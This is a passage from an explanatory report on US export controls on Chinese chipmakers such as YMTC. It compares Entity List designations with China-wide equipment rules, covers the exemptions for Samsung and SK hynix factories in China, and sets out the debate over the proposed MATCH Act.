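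The closest comparison is with CXMT, which also has state backing and faces the October 2022 equipment rules but is not on the Entity List. CXMT has grown quickly too, and its share sale in July 2026 raised 66.6 billion yuan, twice what YMTC's parent is seeking. YMTC's placement on the Entity List was therefore probably not the main reason for its growth. The comparison doesn't rule out that the placement harmed YMTC, because CXMT makes DRAM, a different kind of memory with its own prices and technical hurdles, and nobody can observe how large YMTC would be today if BIS had left it off the list.

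## How do the listings fit with export rules that cover the whole of China?

BIS restricted YMTC's most important purchases before it put the company on the Entity List. On 7 October 2022 it issued controls on certain items and uses that applied to all buyers in China. These required American suppliers to get a licence to equip YMTC's advanced production. The December listing extended the licence requirement to nearly everything else the company might buy from the United States.

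### The October 2022 rules

Under the October rules, sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI processors, or computers containing them, anywhere in China. They also needed one for certain chipmaking machines, mostly ones that deposit thin layers of metal.

BIS also restricted supplies to advanced chip factories. A seller needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knew the item would help develop or make chips at a Chinese factory whose products met one of these thresholds, set out by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022):

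- NAND flash with 128 layers or more. NAND makers stack memory cells vertically, so more layers store more data in the same area.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch measures how closely the memory cells are packed.
- Logic chips, such as processors, made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with "non-planar" (three-dimensional) transistors.

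Under the China-wide rules, whether an item needs a licence depends on what the factory makes, not how advanced the item is, so even a basic pump can need one. A seller that doesn't know what a factory makes still needs a licence to supply it with chipmaking equipment and materials.

The last restriction required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment for these factories, even if the equipment was foreign and outside the EAR. For example, an American engineer could no longer repair a Japanese machine at YMTC without one.

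BIS said China's policy of military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were for restricted uses, which weakened rules that applied only when an exporter knew of such a use. It therefore wanted controls that did not depend on identifying a military customer. But it still targeted specific organisations in the same rule, giving the new footnote 4 designation to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

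### What each method covers

A countrywide rule covers even new chipmakers that officials have never heard of, but companies can design products to fall just outside its definitions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 processor with slower connections to other chips, which the October rule did not cover. BIS had to rewrite the definition a year later.

Unlike the countrywide rules, a listing can cover every item subject to the EAR, so suppliers can't avoid it by designing a product to fall outside a technical definition. However, it applies only when the named company is a party to the deal.

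Etching machines cut the deep, narrow holes that connect the layers of a NAND chip, so they are essential to making chips with more layers. Suppose the maker of an American etching machine wants to sell it to YMTC or to Samsung, which makes advanced NAND in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and that BIS has not restricted this machine individually.

| Destination | Date | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
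|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC factory making 128-layer chips | Before 7 October 2022 | Generally no | Not applicable |
| Same factory | After the October rules | Yes, because of the chips it makes | Presumption of denial |
| Same factory | After the December listing | Yes, on both grounds | Presumption of denial |
| Hypothetical YMTC factory making only older chips | After the October rules | Generally no | Not applicable |
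| Same hypothetical factory | After the December listing | Yes, because YMTC is the buyer | Presumption of denial |
| Samsung's Xi'an factory | After the October rules | Yes, unless BIS grants an exemption | Case by case |

The listing made little difference to the chance of getting a licence to ship the etcher to YMTC's advanced factory, because BIS would already have refused it by default. It made much more difference to the older factory and to goods not used directly in chipmaking, such as office computers. Exporters also could no longer rely on the argument that a particular machine was only for older chips.

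Samsung's factory makes the same kind of product as YMTC's, but the rules treat it differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* said that license applications for Chinese-owned factories would face a presumption of denial, while BIS would consider those for factories owned by multinationals individually. The YMTC listing does not affect Samsung.

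### Hayashi's report and the allied factories

Even case-by-case review was too slow for the foreign chipmakers. According to industry sources cited by Reuters, the administration had meant to spare them the worst of the rules, but the published text did not exempt them. Four days later, the administration allowed at least two non-Chinese companies with factories in China to receive restricted goods without their suppliers having to seek licences. These exemptions lasted a year.

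In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials planned to let South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers keep and expand their Chinese factories. A news aggregator credits the story to Hayashi. TechHQ's summary of it, *South Korea and Taiwan allowed to continue Chinese operations*, says that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told an industry gathering that the government would extend the exemptions. The Journal's sources were several people who attended, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The story was about the October rules, not the Entity List.

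In October 2023 the government did what Estevez had described and made the Samsung and SK hynix factories "verified end users", which could receive American equipment without separate approvals, according to The Korea Times' *US eases export controls on chip manufacturing equipment for Samsung, SK factories* (2023). It also extended the waiver for the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that the controls were meant to limit the transfer of technology to China, not to cause trouble for foreign firms there. Another analyst warned that blocking the foreign factories would send their customers to Chinese ones, leaving Washington with less control and visibility.

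In August 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department moved to revoke the open-ended permissions, which it called a "loophole". KEYT, an American television station, reported that the department planned to license the companies to keep their Chinese factories running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The department then gave Samsung and SK hynix annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026, according to LexisNexis' *U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

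The ban on upgrades seems to have been less strict in practice than it sounded. By October 2026 both companies were modernising their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory, according to Коммерсантъ (2026), a Russian newspaper summarising a Reuters report. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington.

Expansion has been harder. In November 2026 American officials were holding up equipment for SK hynix's factory in Dalian, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK hynix had argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for new memory factories in New York. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, has since given up its option on the New York site, where it had planned a $45 billion complex. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, presents this as proof that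 the export controls undermine American manufacturing. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, and a project of this size can fail for several reasons, but the New York governor's office also blamed Washington for failing to remove the obstacles.

### Later rules

BIS has increasingly combined listings with countrywide rules. On 2 December 2024, it made 140 additions to the Entity List and restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data quickly. It also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software.

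These limits applied across China, but BIS also created a "footnote 5" designation for particular companies on the Entity List. The designation extends American controls to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for those companies, much as footnote 4 does for chips. Some countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt.

The package was a compromise. Fortune (2024) reported days before it came out that officials had dropped some stricter ideas after negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands and hearing from American chip-equipment makers, who warned of "catastrophic harm" to their business.

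The September 2025 ownership rule covered businesses at least half owned by listed parties, with those parties' stakes added together. If YMTC owned 30 per cent of a supplier and another listed company owned 25 per cent, the supplier would be subject to the restrictions even if BIS had never named it. Exporters would have had to investigate their customers' shareholders, and to get a licence if they could not resolve doubts about ownership.

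In December 2026 the ownership rule was still suspended, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). When the bureau extended the suspension, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months. Beijing attributed its decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ownership rule, meant to stop evasion, has thus become something the two governments bargain over.

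In November 2026 BIS tried another way to reach companies without naming them, based on where they are headquartered. Data centres outside China now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS also extended licence requirements for advanced computing goods to five countries where it saw a risk of diversion, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The rule could reach companies that might replace Megaspeed and the six others BIS listed that month.

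### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a much broader control on equipment. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would combine countrywide restrictions with controls on named companies. As Senate Democrats describe it, the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make for themselves, and would prohibit selling or servicing it anywhere in those countries. It would also impose controls on every facility run by YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, SMIC and the foundry Hua Hong.

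The bill is mainly meant to restrict suppliers outside the United States, whose machines YMTC's listing often does not cover. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching American controls. If they did not, Washington would extend its controls to foreign equipment that uses American software, technology or components, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

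The ban on servicing could have a quicker effect than the ban on sales. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so YMTC could lose the use of some foreign machines it already owns. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also points out that future administrations could not reverse these controls on their own. BIS can suspend its own rules, as it did with the ownership rule, but only Congress can repeal a law.

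In early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip export measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders of both chambers needed.

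### Should Washington list companies or restrict the whole country?

The argument for country-wide limits is that officials cannot name companies as fast as China can create them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, made this case to Congress in 2025 and called for limits on equipment for all of China. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) similarly accuses YMTC, other chipmakers and several Chinese toolmakers of exploiting gaps in the current controls.

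Earlier cases support part of this argument. BIS has said that two companies it listed in 2025 had obtained American equipment for SMIC, so a seller that checked only its customer's name could have missed the actual user. Politics can also keep a company off the list, as when the administration held off on listing CXMT. A House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of these purchases were legal. The committee recommended country-wide restrictions partly because foreign suppliers could sell to Chinese companies that American suppliers could not sell to.

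Defenders of narrower controls can cite the same $38 billion to show what is at stake. Toolmakers use revenue from China to pay for research, and if only American companies have to stop selling, their competitors will make the sales and China will still get the machines. The warnings of catastrophe deserve some scepticism because they came from companies lobbying against the rules, but the potential losses are large. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, says the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk for ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

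The bill's sponsors reply that it would remove this unfairness by holding everyone to the same limits. The same limits would answer the American toolmakers' complaint about foreign competition, but they would not restore the toolmakers' lost sales, and they would move much of the cost onto allies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has objected that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, 葉 reports, and the Dutch government considers the bill an unacceptable overreach of American jurisdiction. These objections matter because Washington needs allied governments' help to find out who is shipping and servicing what. Supporters answer that consultation has been tried for years and that allies have moved too slowly.

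South Korea's interests are divided. In the Korean business report *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, 고 (2026) expects the bill to burden Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China, but also to slow YMTC and CXMT, which could help the two Korean companies keep their lead. Beijing objects to the whole approach, and when lawmakers moved to put three export measures into the defence bill in July, it called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

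The hardest disagreement is over whether wider limits would push China to replace foreign equipment with its own sooner, as the existing limits may have done at YMTC. Supporters of wider limits reply that Washington would restrict only chokepoint equipment, which China is least able to replace.

How well that reply works depends on the machine. The sponsors' main example is immersion lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns through a film of water. They say China cannot produce these machines for itself. The reply is weaker for etchers, which ChinaTalk includes among the equipment the bill would cover, because the Chinese company AMEC already sells them to domestic chipmakers. Cutting off foreign etchers would still hurt factories that need the best ones, but it would also send AMEC more orders.
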